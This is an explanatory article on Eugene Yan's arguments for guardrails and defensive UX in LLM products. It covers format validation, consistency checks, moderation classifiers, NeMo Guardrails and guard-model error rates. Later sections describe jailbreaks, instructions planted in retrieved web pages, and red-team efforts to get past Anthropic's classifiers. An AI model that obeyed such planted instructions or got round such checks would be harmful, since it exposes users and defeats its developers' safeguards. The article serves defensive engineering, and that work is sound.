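# Eugene Yan on guardrails and defensive UX for LLM products

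## What Eugene Yan argues about LLM products

Eugene Yan is a machine-learning engineer who writes about building products on large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and answer a prompt by generating more of it. LLMs sometimes give wrong answers, and these usually read as fluently as correct ones. In 2023 Yan argued that anyone who builds on an LLM therefore needs two protections, guardrails and defensive UX (user experience). A guardrail is an automatic check on a model's input or output that can block, repair or regenerate it before it takes effect. Defensive UX means designing the interface on the assumption that the model will make errors, and helping users notice, dismiss or correct them.

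Yan was an applied scientist at Amazon when the main texts appeared. He worked there on book recommendations and later, according to Stackforce's *Eugene Yan*, which reproduces his professional profile, on guardrails against unsafe content, hallucinations and linguistic errors in AI-generated text. Before that he had led machine learning at the online retailer Lazada and at a healthcare startup. In December 2025 he reported a promotion to Principal Applied Scientist in *2025 Year in Review*. He is now a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic, according to his website. The Stackforce profile dates the move to January 2026, and AI Engineer's *Eugene Yan*, a conference speaker page, gives the same year. The arguments about guardrails and defensive UX are Yan's own, not Anthropic's, and he published most of them before joining the company.

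### Seven patterns and the problems behind them

Yan's *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products* (July 2023) starts from a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that a self-driving car is easy to demo going round the block but takes a decade to turn into a product. Yan thinks LLMs are the same kind of problem. He offers seven patterns for getting from demo to product: evals (repeatable tests of how well a model or product does a task), retrieval-augmented generation (fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt), fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), caching (storing answers for reuse), guardrails, defensive UX, and collecting user feedback.

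Yan arranges the patterns on two axes. One runs from the data to the user, and the other runs from improving performance, which he calls offensive, to reducing cost and risk, which he calls defensive. Guardrails and defensive UX are on the defensive side because they reduce the damage a model's mistakes can do without changing the model itself.

Yan justifies guardrails and defensive UX separately. Output that sounds good may still be malformed, false or harmful, so software should validate it before anyone relies on it. Models also make mistakes and can answer the same question differently on different days, so the interface should prepare users for errors and handle them gracefully. The two arguments are connected because no check catches everything. In *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part I)*, Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024) reported that 5 to 10% of outputs contained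 factual inconsistencies, meaning statements that the source does not support, and that model providers found it hard to get below 2% even on simple summaries. Those figures describe the models of 2024, but the reasoning holds for any error rate above zero, because even a small rate produces many failures at high volume. O'Reilly's *evals are not all you need* gives the example of a support bot that handles 5,000 conversations a day with a 95% success rate and still fails 250 times a day. A guardrail may stop most of these failures, but users have to rely on the interface for the rest.

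In *How to Match LLM Patterns to Problems* (August 2023), published a month after the first essay, Yan starts from what goes wrong and lists eight problems, among them missing metrics, slow responses and unreliable output. He divides unreliable output into syntactic and semantic errors. A syntactic error breaks a required format such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data, or leaves generated code that does not run. A semantic error is output that is harmful, non-factual, off-topic or incoherent. The distinction matters for guardrails because a parser can check whether a text is valid JSON, but no comparable procedure can check whether a summary is true. Defensive UX addresses a separate problem on the list, "customer experience paper cuts". A team that accepts that its model will sometimes be inaccurate must work out how to admit this to users, soften the effect and still earn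 their trust over time.

The last problem on the list is that companies may not know whether their model helps or hurts customers. Yan repeats a second-hand story about someone who replaced a customer support team with an LLM for two weeks, then withdrew it because an A/B test, which compares two versions of a service on separate groups of customers, showed losses 12 times as high with the LLM. He uses the story to argue that a team should measure how its product affects customers. It can hardly count as evidence for guardrails, because Yan does not say whether the bot had any or what counted as a loss, and he names neither the company nor the person who told him the story.

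### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a shopper asks an online shop's assistant whether opened headphones can be returned. An input guardrail first checks the question and blocks it if it is abusive or tries to manipulate the model. The guardrail may search for forbidden strings or run a moderation classifier, a model that labels text as acceptable or not. This question passes, so the software retrieves the shop's return policy and adds it to the prompt, and the model drafts an answer.

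Output guardrails then check the draft for form, harmful content and consistency with the policy. If it passes, the shopper sees it. If it fails, the software can sometimes repair it, for instance by deleting a stranger's phone number. Otherwise, it can ask the model for a new draft and check that too, or show a fixed message. Yan and colleagues recommend a fixed message, a plain "I don't know", when retrieval finds no relevant document. They also advise teams to log every input and record when no output arrives, since a filter may have blocked the answer or the model provider may just have been slow.

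All of this takes time. If the model takes two seconds to write a draft and the checks take half a second, the shopper waits two and a half seconds if the first draft passes and five if only the second does. Even two and a half seconds is too slow for some products. Yan mentions uses that need the whole output, guardrails included, within a few hundred milliseconds.

The usual remedy for slow generation is streaming, in which the interface displays each word as the model produces it. Yan says streaming greatly improves the user experience, but it conflicts with guardrails that check the whole answer, because the user has read most of the answer before the check can begin. The product can withhold the text until the check finishes, which loses the benefit of streaming. It can check each sentence separately, but may miss errors that only show when two sentences are compared. Or it can stream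 the answer and withdraw it if it fails the check, but the user may already have acted on it.

Caching avoids the dilemma when users keep asking for the same thing. For example, the software can generate a summary of product reviews once, check it, and store it under the product's identification number, so that later visitors get a vetted answer in milliseconds. Yan warns against reusing an answer when a new request merely resembles an old one. A request about "Mission Impossible 2" could then return the summary of "Mission Impossible 3", even if the guardrail had checked that summary correctly.

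### What it means for a check to work

Many guardrails return a score rather than a verdict, and the team has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software treats an output as defective. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100 answers, of which 10 are defective, and a check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Answers flagged | Defective answers caught | Good answers flagged | Recall | Precision |
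|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

Recall is the share of real defects that the check catches, which is 8 out of 10 at the middle threshold. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are defective, which is 8 out of 12. The other four flagged outputs are good answers, or false positives, and each one causes a shopper an unnecessary refusal or delay. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives.

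Precision also depends on how often the model errs. If the shop keeps the middle threshold but switches to a better model, one that makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers instead of 10 in 100, the check still catches 8 of the 10. But it also still flags 4 in every 90 good answers, which produces 44 false positives among 990 good answers. Precision falls from 67% to about 15%. An unchanged guardrail that was useful with a weak model can thus become mostly a nuisance with a strong one.

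### Evals and guardrails

Yan and colleagues point out that the same code can serve as both an eval and a guardrail if the eval is reference-free, meaning it needs only the input and output and no human-written answer. For example, a team can test whether summaries agree with their source documents. It can run this test on a thousand stored summaries to compare two prompts, or use it as a guardrail by checking a new summary before deciding whether to display it. An eval that compares the output with a human-written answer cannot be used as a guardrail, because nobody has written an answer to a question a customer has just asked.

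Two of the report's co-authors, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, distinguish guardrails from evaluators more sharply in *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, part of their FAQ, *AI Evals*. They write that guardrails sit directly in the path between request and response. Guardrails typically have a few milliseconds to run and use simple checks such as keyword lists, format validators and small classifiers to catch clear-cut failures with serious consequences. Teams treat false positives as product bugs. Evaluators usually run after the user has the answer and measure subtler qualities such as factual correctness. Their results feed dashboards and regression tests without blocking anything.

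This can mostly be reconciled with the 2024 report, although the emphasis differs on one point. Yan and colleagues recommend a guardrail against factual inconsistency, while Husain and Shankar assign factual correctness to the evaluators. Husain and Shankar supply most of the reconciliation in *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, where they say that a subset of evaluators can be, under two conditions. The evaluator has to be fast and cheap enough to run while the user waits, and its errors have to be the less harmful kind for the application. With medical advice, letting a bad answer through may do more harm than blocking a good one, while in a creative application the reverse may be true. By that standard they would almost never make a user wait for a slow LLM-as-judge (an LLM prompted to assess the output of an LLM), except perhaps for a minority of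 borderline cases that quicker checks refer to it.

The 2024 report describes which evals can serve as guardrails in principle, and the FAQ adds the drawbacks of using them that way. The kind of product probably explains much of the remaining difference. Yan often uses summaries as an example, and software can often prepare a summary before anyone asks for it, which leaves time for a slow check that a chat reply doesn't allow.

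The threshold should also differ between the two uses. For evaluators, Yan prioritises recall on the failing cases in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (November 2025) and asks only for decent precision, because an engineer can read a false alarm in a test in a minute. The same evaluator needs a stricter threshold in the live path, where a false alarm leaves a customer without an answer. In *How to Work and Compound with AI* (May 2026), Yan describes the general rule as a ladder of verification, with cheap deterministic checks on the lowest rungs and expensive judgement at the top. A team should deal with each problem on the lowest rung it can. Yan was describing his own work with coding models, but Husain and Shankar recommend the same order for products.

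These checks don't help a team decide which failures to look for. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* (April 2025), Yan objects to teams that add another tool, metric or judge in the hope that it will fix a poor product. He argues that they need the scientific method. The team reads its inputs and outputs and watches how users behave. It labels examples, ideally half successes and half failures, and forms a hypothesis about why a particular failure occurs, such as retrieval returning the wrong document or instructions conflicting. Then it changes one thing and keeps the change only if the measured results improve on a baseline. Automated evaluators extend this work to more outputs than people could read, but people still have to sample and label outputs regularly, or the evaluators drift from human judgement unnoticed.

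The argument applies equally to guardrails, and it corrects part of Yan's earlier scheme. In August 2023 he had grouped guardrails with caching and defensive UX, as matters of infrastructure and interface more than of data. But filling in a table like the one above requires labelled examples, and a team that installs a ready-made guardrail without them does not know the guardrail's recall or precision. Husain and Shankar likewise warn against using off-the-shelf LLM guardrails without reading their prompts.

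Evaluating an LLM product can take more labelled outputs than a team expects. In his November 2025 essay, Yan gives the example of a product that must keep its defect rate under 5%. If a test finds that 3% of 200 outputs are defective, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the team cannot yet say that it has met the requirement. With 400 outputs and the same 3% defect rate, the upper end falls to 4.7%, and the team can say so. Yan has also seen human annotators miss as many as half of the defects after reading hundreds of samples, and he would consider an automated evaluator successful if it did better than they do.

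## Checks on form and on consistency with the source

A program can check a text's format without analyzing its meaning, because a format has fixed rules. In 2023 developers had two ways to enforce such rules on an LLM. Guardrails AI, an open-source library, validates the output after the model finishes. Guidance, a library Microsoft released that year, constrains the output as the model generates it, so that it cannot break the format.

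### Two ways to get the format right

With Guardrails AI, a developer first writes a schema, which lists the fields that the output must contain and the type and permitted values of each. The library adds these requirements to the prompt and runs validators on the output. In *Trust, but Verify*, the company's co-founder, Shreya Rajpal (2023), listed what the software can do when a check fails. It can return the output to the model with an explanation of the broken rule and ask for a new version, delete the offending part, correct it with ordinary code, hand over to another system, or decline to answer. It can also log the failure and let the output through, which doesn't protect the user. Asking again takes time and money, and the new version may fail too, so the developer has to limit the number of attempts.

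Guidance acts earlier, while the LLM is writing. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one. In a JSON record with a name and a price, the braces, field names and colons are known in advance, so Guidance inserts them and leaves only the values to the model. Where the format allows several continuations, the software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero before it draws, a technique called constrained decoding. If the price must be a whole number, the model can follow a 4 with another digit or end the field, but it cannot write "forty". Guidance AI, the project behind the library, reports that its current engine takes about 50 millionths of a second to work out the permitted tokens, so the user notices no delay. Yan advised developers to use this kind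 of structural guidance whenever possible.

Neither method helps with a text that has the right form and the wrong meaning. Suppose a manager at the online shop asks for the orders from May 2023 that arrived late, and the model writes this database query in SQL:

```sql
SELECT id, ordered_at
FROM orders
WHERE ordered_at >= '2023-05-01'
  AND ordered_at < '2023-06-01'
  AND shipped_at > expected_delivery_date;
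```

A parser confirms that this is valid SQL. A second check finds all four column names in the database, and a third confirms that both dates exist and fall within the years covered by the shop's records. The query runs and returns a list of orders. But it compares the promised date with the day the parcel left the warehouse instead of the day it arrived. An order promised for 10 May, shipped on 8 May and delivered on 14 May is therefore missing from the list, although it was late. The manager is unlikely to notice, because the list does contain some late orders, those shipped after they were due.

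Rajpal recommended running generated queries in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the database) and returning any errors to the model. She said this made queries substantially more correct but gave no figure. The method can only help with mistakes that trigger a database error, such as a misspelt column name, so it would not help with the query above, which runs without one.

### What model providers took over

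When a team uses a hosted model, the provider is best placed to constrain the tokens because its servers generate them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a service that does this. On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4 model from June 2023 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Training a newer model on schemas raised this to 93%, and constrained decoding raised it to 100%. By May 2025, according to Guidance AI, OpenAI had switched to Guidance's engine for the feature. According to OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, developers no longer need to validate the format or retry. They still have to handle refusals and outputs that stop early, for instance at the length limit.

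The guarantee covers only what the schema specifies. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI illustrated the feature with a request for late orders much like the manager's. The example schema permits seven names for the columns to display, but it accepts any text as the name of a column to filter by. A model could therefore filter on a column that does not exist and still match the schema. A team that relies on structured output needs to look for such gaps in its schema and keep ordinary checks to cover them. OpenAI also warned that the values inside valid JSON can be wrong.

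Built-in structured output has removed much of the original need for a library that validates JSON and asks the model again when the JSON is invalid. Guardrails AI is still widely used, partly because its validators also check for problems such as personal data and unsupported claims. Harvey (2026), which sells AI agents for legal work, announced on 9 September that it had acquired the company behind the library, and said the library was downloaded more than 250,000 times a month.

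Users of the library also had to make changes in 2026, when Guardrails AI retired its private registry of validators and the servers where it ran some of their models. Developers now install validators from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and run the models themselves or on a server of their choice. The company's migration guide gives the cutoff as 6 August, while AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a company profile, gives 25 August. A guardrail library can itself be a security risk. On 11 May an attacker published a malicious version of the package on PyPI, and researchers identified it within about two hours, according to the US standards agency NIST.

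### Three ways to compare an answer with its source

Yan (2023), in *AI Engineer 2023 Keynote*, described three ways of estimating factual consistency, which cannot be checked against a grammar. The first came from research on summarisation.

That method is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The premise "John likes all fruits" entails "John likes apples", contradicts "John dislikes apples", and is neutral on "John eats apples daily". To check a summary, the software uses the source as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a hypothesis. If the shop's policy allows returns within 14 days, an answer that promises 30 days contradicts it.

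Yan recommended checking sentence by sentence because one false sentence can go undetected among several true ones. In an example from his talk, an NLI model given the whole document and the whole summary passed the summary, although its last sentence was wrong. The same model found the error when it checked the sentences separately. In the research behind the example, accuracy also rose as the researchers split the source document first into paragraphs and then into sentences.

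Comparing sentence by sentence takes more computation. A three-sentence answer and a 20-sentence policy require 60 comparisons instead of one. A claim that combines two sentences of the policy may also look unsupported when the model compares it with only one of them at a time.

The second method is sampling, which Yan illustrated with SelfCheckGPT, a technique for detecting hallucinations. The software generates several answers to the same request with the model and measures how well they agree, for example by counting shared phrases. If five drafts give the return period as 14, 30, 7, 14 and 60 days, the model is probably guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can misread the policy in the same way every time. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, from August 2024, reviewed SelfCheckGPT's original results, which came from encyclopedia-style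 biographies written by GPT-3. The best version, which used an LLM to compare the samples, scored 0.93 out of 1 on obviously false sentences but only 0.53 on partly false ones. A small NLI model did the comparison almost as well.

The third method is to give a strong LLM the source and the answer and ask it for a verdict or a score. In 2023 this required GPT-4, which was expensive, and Yan said he had seen simpler methods do better at this task. He advised teams to start with those.

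A fourth idea is to use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which would take almost no extra computation. Yan and colleagues advised against relying on this, because a high probability may mean only that a sentence is fluent. They did recommend an exact check that also takes little computation, in which ordinary code verifies that the software retrieved the documents named in a structured answer.

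All of these methods can pass a false statement. If the shop has shortened its return period but nobody has updated the policy page, an answer that repeats the old period is consistent with its source and still misleads the customer. The methods can also reject a true statement. One of Yan's datasets labels a summary as inconsistent because it gives an actress's date of birth, which does not appear in the source passage, though the date may well be correct. This strictness is usually sensible for a shop assistant, since the team can correct its own policy page but cannot vouch for what else the model learned in training.

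### Yan's finetuning experiment

A team can use an NLI model as a consistency check without training it further, but the model may perform poorly. In *Out-of-Domain Finetuning to Bootstrap Hallucination Detection*, Yan tested how much further training helps and whether the examples have to come from the same kind of text that the product handles. He used a version of BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, that had already been trained on NLI.

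Such a model gives a probability for each of the three NLI classes. Yan dropped the neutral class and rescaled the other two so that they added up to 1:

probability of inconsistency = contradiction / (contradiction + entailment)

Leaving out the neutral probability is simple, but it can hide unsupported claims. Suppose the model rates a sentence as 80% neutral, 15% entailment and 5% contradiction. Yan's formula gives a 25% probability of inconsistency, even though the model's probability that the source supports the sentence is only 15%. *Auto-GDA* (Leemann, Petridis and colleagues, 2025) instead counts everything that the source does not entail as unsupported, which would give 85% here. Further training can teach a model to treat invented details as contradictions, which may be part of why Yan's original model needed it.

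Yan tested his models on news summaries from the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB). He removed the articles from one of its two news sources because their quality was poor, kept one consistent and one inconsistent summary for each remaining article, and set aside 100 articles for validation. The errors in the inconsistent summaries are subtle. For example, one article reports that a ferry operator now boards cars and pedestrians separately after a complaint, but the inconsistent summary describes this as the launch of a new service.

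Yan used the Unified Summarization Benchmark (USB), which contains summaries of Wikipedia articles before and after human editing, for prior training. The table shows the results on the 100 news articles. PR AUC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this balanced data, and a perfect check would score 1.

| Further training | PR AUC | Recall at threshold 0.8 | Precision at threshold 0.8 |
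|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | not reported | not reported |
| Wikipedia only (3 passes) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| News only (10 passes) | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia (3), then news (10) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The validation set had 100 inconsistent summaries, so the model trained only on news, with a recall of 0.02, caught two of them. The model trained on both news and Wikipedia caught 50 and wrongly flagged about five consistent summaries. Training on Wikipedia alone had hardly helped, so a team that tested it separately would probably have discarded it.

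The Wikipedia data was also flawed because its labels treat every edited sentence as inconsistent, even where the editor had only added a missing "the". The model's PR AUC on Wikipedia summaries rose from 0.62 to 0.92 after it was trained on this data. Yan could not tell how far it had learned to detect factual errors rather than bad grammar, though some of what it learned evidently carried over to news.

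A team may need fewer labelled examples of its own if a related public dataset exists. But the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the Wikipedia examples themselves, because the best model also had more training in total and Yan reported no run with extra passes over the news data alone.

### What those figures would mean in a product

Half of Yan's test summaries were inconsistent, far more than in most products. We can illustrate how the best model would do at a realistic rate with a hypothetical set of 10,000 summaries, 5% of them inconsistent. This assumes that the model works as well on the new summaries as it did on the news articles.

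At a recall of 0.50, the check catches 250 of the 500 inconsistent summaries. Its precision of 0.91 on balanced data implies that it also wrongly flags about 5% of the 9,500 good summaries, or about 475. It therefore blocks 725 summaries, of which only about a third are inconsistent. Of the 9,275 that users see, 250 are still inconsistent, so the error rate falls from 5% to 2.7%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the software does with the flagged summaries. If it deletes them, 475 users lose a correct summary. If it asks the model for a new draft and checks that too, most of these users get a summary after a delay, and only about 50 of the 10,000 summaries are still blocked after one retry. The share of wrong summaries stays at about 2.7%, because the new drafts also contain errors. This assumes that a new draft is no more likely to be wrong than the first, which is optimistic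 if the source is confusing.

The 5% false-positive estimate is also rough, since it rests on about five summaries out of 100. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which would mean blocking between about 200 and 1,000 good summaries. A team would need many more labelled good summaries than Yan had before promising users a particular rate.

### Early rates and later detectors

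The 5% in this example is the lower end of the 5 to 10% that Yan and colleagues reported in 2024. Their figures were practitioners' estimates for the models of that time, not the results of a published test. Leemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found rates of 15 to 30% even when the model had retrieved documents. The figures differ partly because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ, so none of them can be safely applied to a product built on a 2026 model. If such a product had an inconsistency rate of 1%, only about one in eleven of the flags from Yan's check would be right.

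Early LLM judges had much the same weakness as Yan's small model. In one study Yan reviewed in August 2024, GPT-3.5 recognised over 95% of consistent summaries but only 30 to 60% of inconsistent ones. Overall accuracy hides this weakness, because a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate when 5% of summaries are inconsistent. In another study, GPT-3.5 told factual summaries from hallucinated ones with only 58.5% accuracy, on examples the researchers had chosen to be difficult. More than half of its failures involved statements that were true but conflicted with the text provided.

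A third study got better results by having one LLM cross-examine another about its claims. Repeating the examination three times and taking a majority vote caught 75 to 84% of the errors, with a precision of 82 to 87%. That many calls would be too slow for most live products. All these results are now outdated, since the models involved date from 2023 or earlier.

In a 2025 paper, Leemann and colleagues tested small NLI models and LLMs as checkers of answers drawn from retrieved documents. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a checker ranks a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Existing small NLI models scored about 0.72, while LLMs such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 scored about 0.88 but took around ten times as long. These results go against Yan's 2023 advice to start with simpler methods, at least for teams that use a small model without adapting it.

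The advice looks better once a team adapts the small model to its own documents. Leemann and colleagues did this almost without human labels. An LLM wrote supported and unsupported claims about the documents, a second model estimated whether each label was right, and software rephrased the claims and selected the most useful ones for training. The adapted models performed as well as the LLMs with about a tenth of the computation, and 30 hand-labelled examples were enough to tune the process. Yan had also found that the model needed adapting, but used existing labelled data. The LLMs in this comparison date from 2024, so newer ones may again outperform the small models.

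Some vendors now sell LLM judges, the slow option, ready-made. UiPath's *September 2026* (2026), release notes from an automation software company, announces a preview of a guardrail in which an LLM judges prompts and responses against instructions that the customer writes in plain language. Each check makes a separate LLM call, which the customer pays for in addition to the agent's own usage.

Each of these checks will miss some errors, so Yan and colleagues also try to prevent errors through the prompt. For a meeting summary, they ask the model to list the decisions and who is responsible for each, then compare the list with the transcript before writing. They warn against pursuing consistency alone, because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. A team that does so may end up with summaries that pass every check but tell the reader little.

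## Checks for harmful content and hostile inputs, and their place in AI safety

A summary can agree with its source and still be unfit to show, for example because it repeats a racist remark from a customer's review. Yan therefore treats content safety as a separate kind of guardrail. He suggests a word list or profanity detector for simple cases and an LLM evaluator for complex or nuanced text. He also notes that teams commonly run a moderation classifier on the output.

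### From word lists to LLM evaluators

A word list takes almost no compute to run, and a developer can easily see why it blocked a message. But it misses threats and insults made of ordinary words, and it blocks harmless text that contains a forbidden string. Early internet filters, for example, rejected residents of Scunthorpe, an English town whose name contains an obscenity.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can take the rest of the sentence into account. It needs more computation, though not necessarily much. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a delay of 26 milliseconds for a small classifier, up to 16.6 times shorter than for guards built on LLMs. Classifiers can still flag harmless text because of a single word. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes false alarms over "coke" meaning the drink and "shoot" meaning photography.

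In 2023 Yan thought moderation needed an LLM because an LLM evaluator can apply a policy written in plain language and consider what a remark means in context. In August 2024 he gave more weight to cost, writing that an LLM evaluator is unlikely to match the speed of a small classifier and probably costs more per check. He recommended finetuning a classifier on public data and the team's own labels for guardrails with heavy traffic, and using LLM evaluators during development, where a team checks only a few hundred outputs. The distinction between classifiers and LLM evaluators is less sharp now because many guard models (models trained to screen text for harm) are themselves small LLMs.

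### Checking the input

Yan illustrates input checks with Midjourney, an image generator that in 2023 returned an error when a user asked for explicit images. Refusing at this stage avoids generating an image that the product would have to withhold.

The drawback is that the software has to accept or refuse a message before the model has answered it. It may refuse a nurse's question about overdose thresholds even though the answer would have been harmless and useful. An innocent question can also lead to a harmful answer, which an input check cannot catch. The software also has to check any product reviews or web pages that the shop's assistant retrieves, because an outsider may have planted instructions for the model in them.

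Some answers are harmful only as a reply to a particular question. For example, "Sure, here is the recipe" is fine if the customer asked about bread. A guard therefore needs both the question and the answer as input, but it may then learn to rely on the question alone. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first word, so the guard could score well without using the answer. The researchers trained it further on answers that broke this pattern and combined the two versions, which reduced false positives by 38%.

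The finished guard scores each token as the model generates it, so the product can check an answer while streaming it instead of holding back the whole answer. The product can stop the stream when harm appears, but the user still sees whatever came before that point. The check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 chip screens 64 answers at once.

### NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA for controlling whole conversations. The paper *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls each control a rail. If the shop does not want its assistant to discuss politics, the developer writes a few sample questions, such as "Who should I vote for?", and gives them a common label. The developer then writes a flow, a short script that makes the assistant decline to answer any message with that label. NVIDIA created a language for these scripts,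 Colang, which mixes English and Python.

When a customer writes, the software finds the sample messages most similar to the new one and has an LLM label the new message in the same style. It then looks for a flow that matches the label. If it finds one, it takes the next step from that flow. Otherwise, the LLM proposes a step. Finally, the LLM writes a reply that carries out the step. Because each call has to wait for the previous one, a guarded reply took about three times as long as an unguarded one. It also cost about three times as much.

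Rebedea and colleagues tested the software on 231 banking questions of 77 types, and it often chose the wrong next step. With the best model, it chose the right step for 83% of the questions when it could draw on all the sample messages, and 63% when it had one sample per type.

Moderation uses separate LLM calls. Before the assistant answers, the software asks an LLM whether the customer's message would make a language model break moderation policies, and it requests a plain yes or no. Once the assistant has drafted a reply, the software asks whether the draft is legal, ethical and harmless. Rebedea and colleagues tried this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with two OpenAI models of the time:

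| Model and checks | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input check | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, input and output checks | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, input and output checks | about 99% | 2% |

Both models are now obsolete, but they illustrate how much the checks' contribution can depend on the model. With text-davinci-003, most of the blocking came from the checks. Because of its training, gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93 of the 100 harmful requests on its own, and the checks stopped only about six more. Rebedea and colleagues therefore advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

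Yan contrasts NeMo Guardrails with the more deterministic validators of Guardrails AI. A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same input, so a developer can predict it. An LLM check can recognise a threat that contains no forbidden word, but its result may change with the wording of the prompt, and it may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the draft.

By late 2026 NeMo Guardrails combined both approaches. NVIDIA now presents it as a library for both chatbots and agents, which are LLM systems that take actions through tools over many steps. Before an agent uses a tool, the library can check the tool's name and the agent's inputs against rules the developer has declared. It can also check what the tool returns before the model reads it, detect attempts to manipulate the model, keep a conversation on topic and mask personal data, in some cases with Guardrails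 AI's validators. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* reports that the software company includes the library in its OpenShift AI platform.

Teams also have to consider what happens when a check malfunctions. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list a fix for cases where the library cannot read a safety model's verdict. The library now reports an error in these cases, but it previously treated the content as having passed. A team that counted only blocked messages would hardly have noticed the fault.

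NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a later test of 215 interactions with a company chatbot built on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. With instructions alone, the chatbot handled 75% of policy violations correctly. Content checks raised this to 83%, a detector of manipulation attempts to 89%, and a topic check to 98.9%. Average response time rose from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. NVIDIA tested its own product on its own questions, and the figures don't include how many legitimate requests the chatbot refused.

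### How often guard models err

Newer tests of guard models do report false positives, and the rates can be high. *Exstill* (2026) compares several guards on harmless prompts that sound harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of these prompts. *Exstill*'s own guard flagged 9.8%, yet it came within one point of the larger Qwen3Guard on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Two guards can therefore score about the same on a standard benchmark while one flags twice as many harmless prompts of this kind.

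In the same comparison, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 75.8 on English prompts but only 56.3 on prompts in five other languages. A shop that tested it only in English would greatly overestimate how well it works for customers who write in other languages.

The choice of harmless examples can also greatly change how many harmful prompts a guard catches in a test. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) sets each guard's threshold so that it flags 1% of the harmless prompts, then measures how many harmful ones it catches. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, Google's ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95%. When they sounded risky, the threshold had to be much stricter and ShieldGemma caught 15 to 31%. Another guard, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in both cases. A team should therefore test a guard on harmless messages from its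 own customers, including those that sound risky.

### Classifiers that model developers run

Model developers also screen traffic themselves. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 to stop jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and they focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

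The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced the extra computation to about 1% and refusals to 0.05% of traffic by screening in two stages. A lightweight check examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate check that takes more computation. A false alarm in the first stage uses computation but does not cause a refusal, so that stage can tolerate many. In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic.

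The low-compute check in the final system is a probe, a simple classifier that adds very little work because it uses numbers the model already computes internally while it writes. Customers of a hosted model normally cannot see these numbers, so a product team benefits from such a check but cannot build one. A classifier for weapons questions does not protect the shop from an abusive or off-topic reply. Its low refusal rate also reflects this narrow scope, and is not comparable with the rates on prompts that researchers chose because they sound harmful.

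Determined attackers still get past some of these checks. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and experts did get around the earlier two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious weakness. That is the lowest rate Anthropic has measured, but an estimate based on a single finding is imprecise. The true rate could plausibly be five times as high, which would exceed the rate for the first generation. People also attempt misuse outside such tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and fraud.

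### What Yan means by "safe"

In his October 2023 talk, Yan explained "safe" by pointing to the categories in which OpenAI's moderation tool scores text, such as hate, harassment, self-harm and violence. Researchers in AI safety also ask whether a model might pursue goals that its developers did not intend (misalignment) and whether very capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Yan takes up neither question in the talk, in the patterns essay or in his 2024 review of LLM evaluators. He does draw on techniques from alignment research. For instance, the review covers Constitutional AI, a training method in which an LLM criticises harmful answers and rewrites them.

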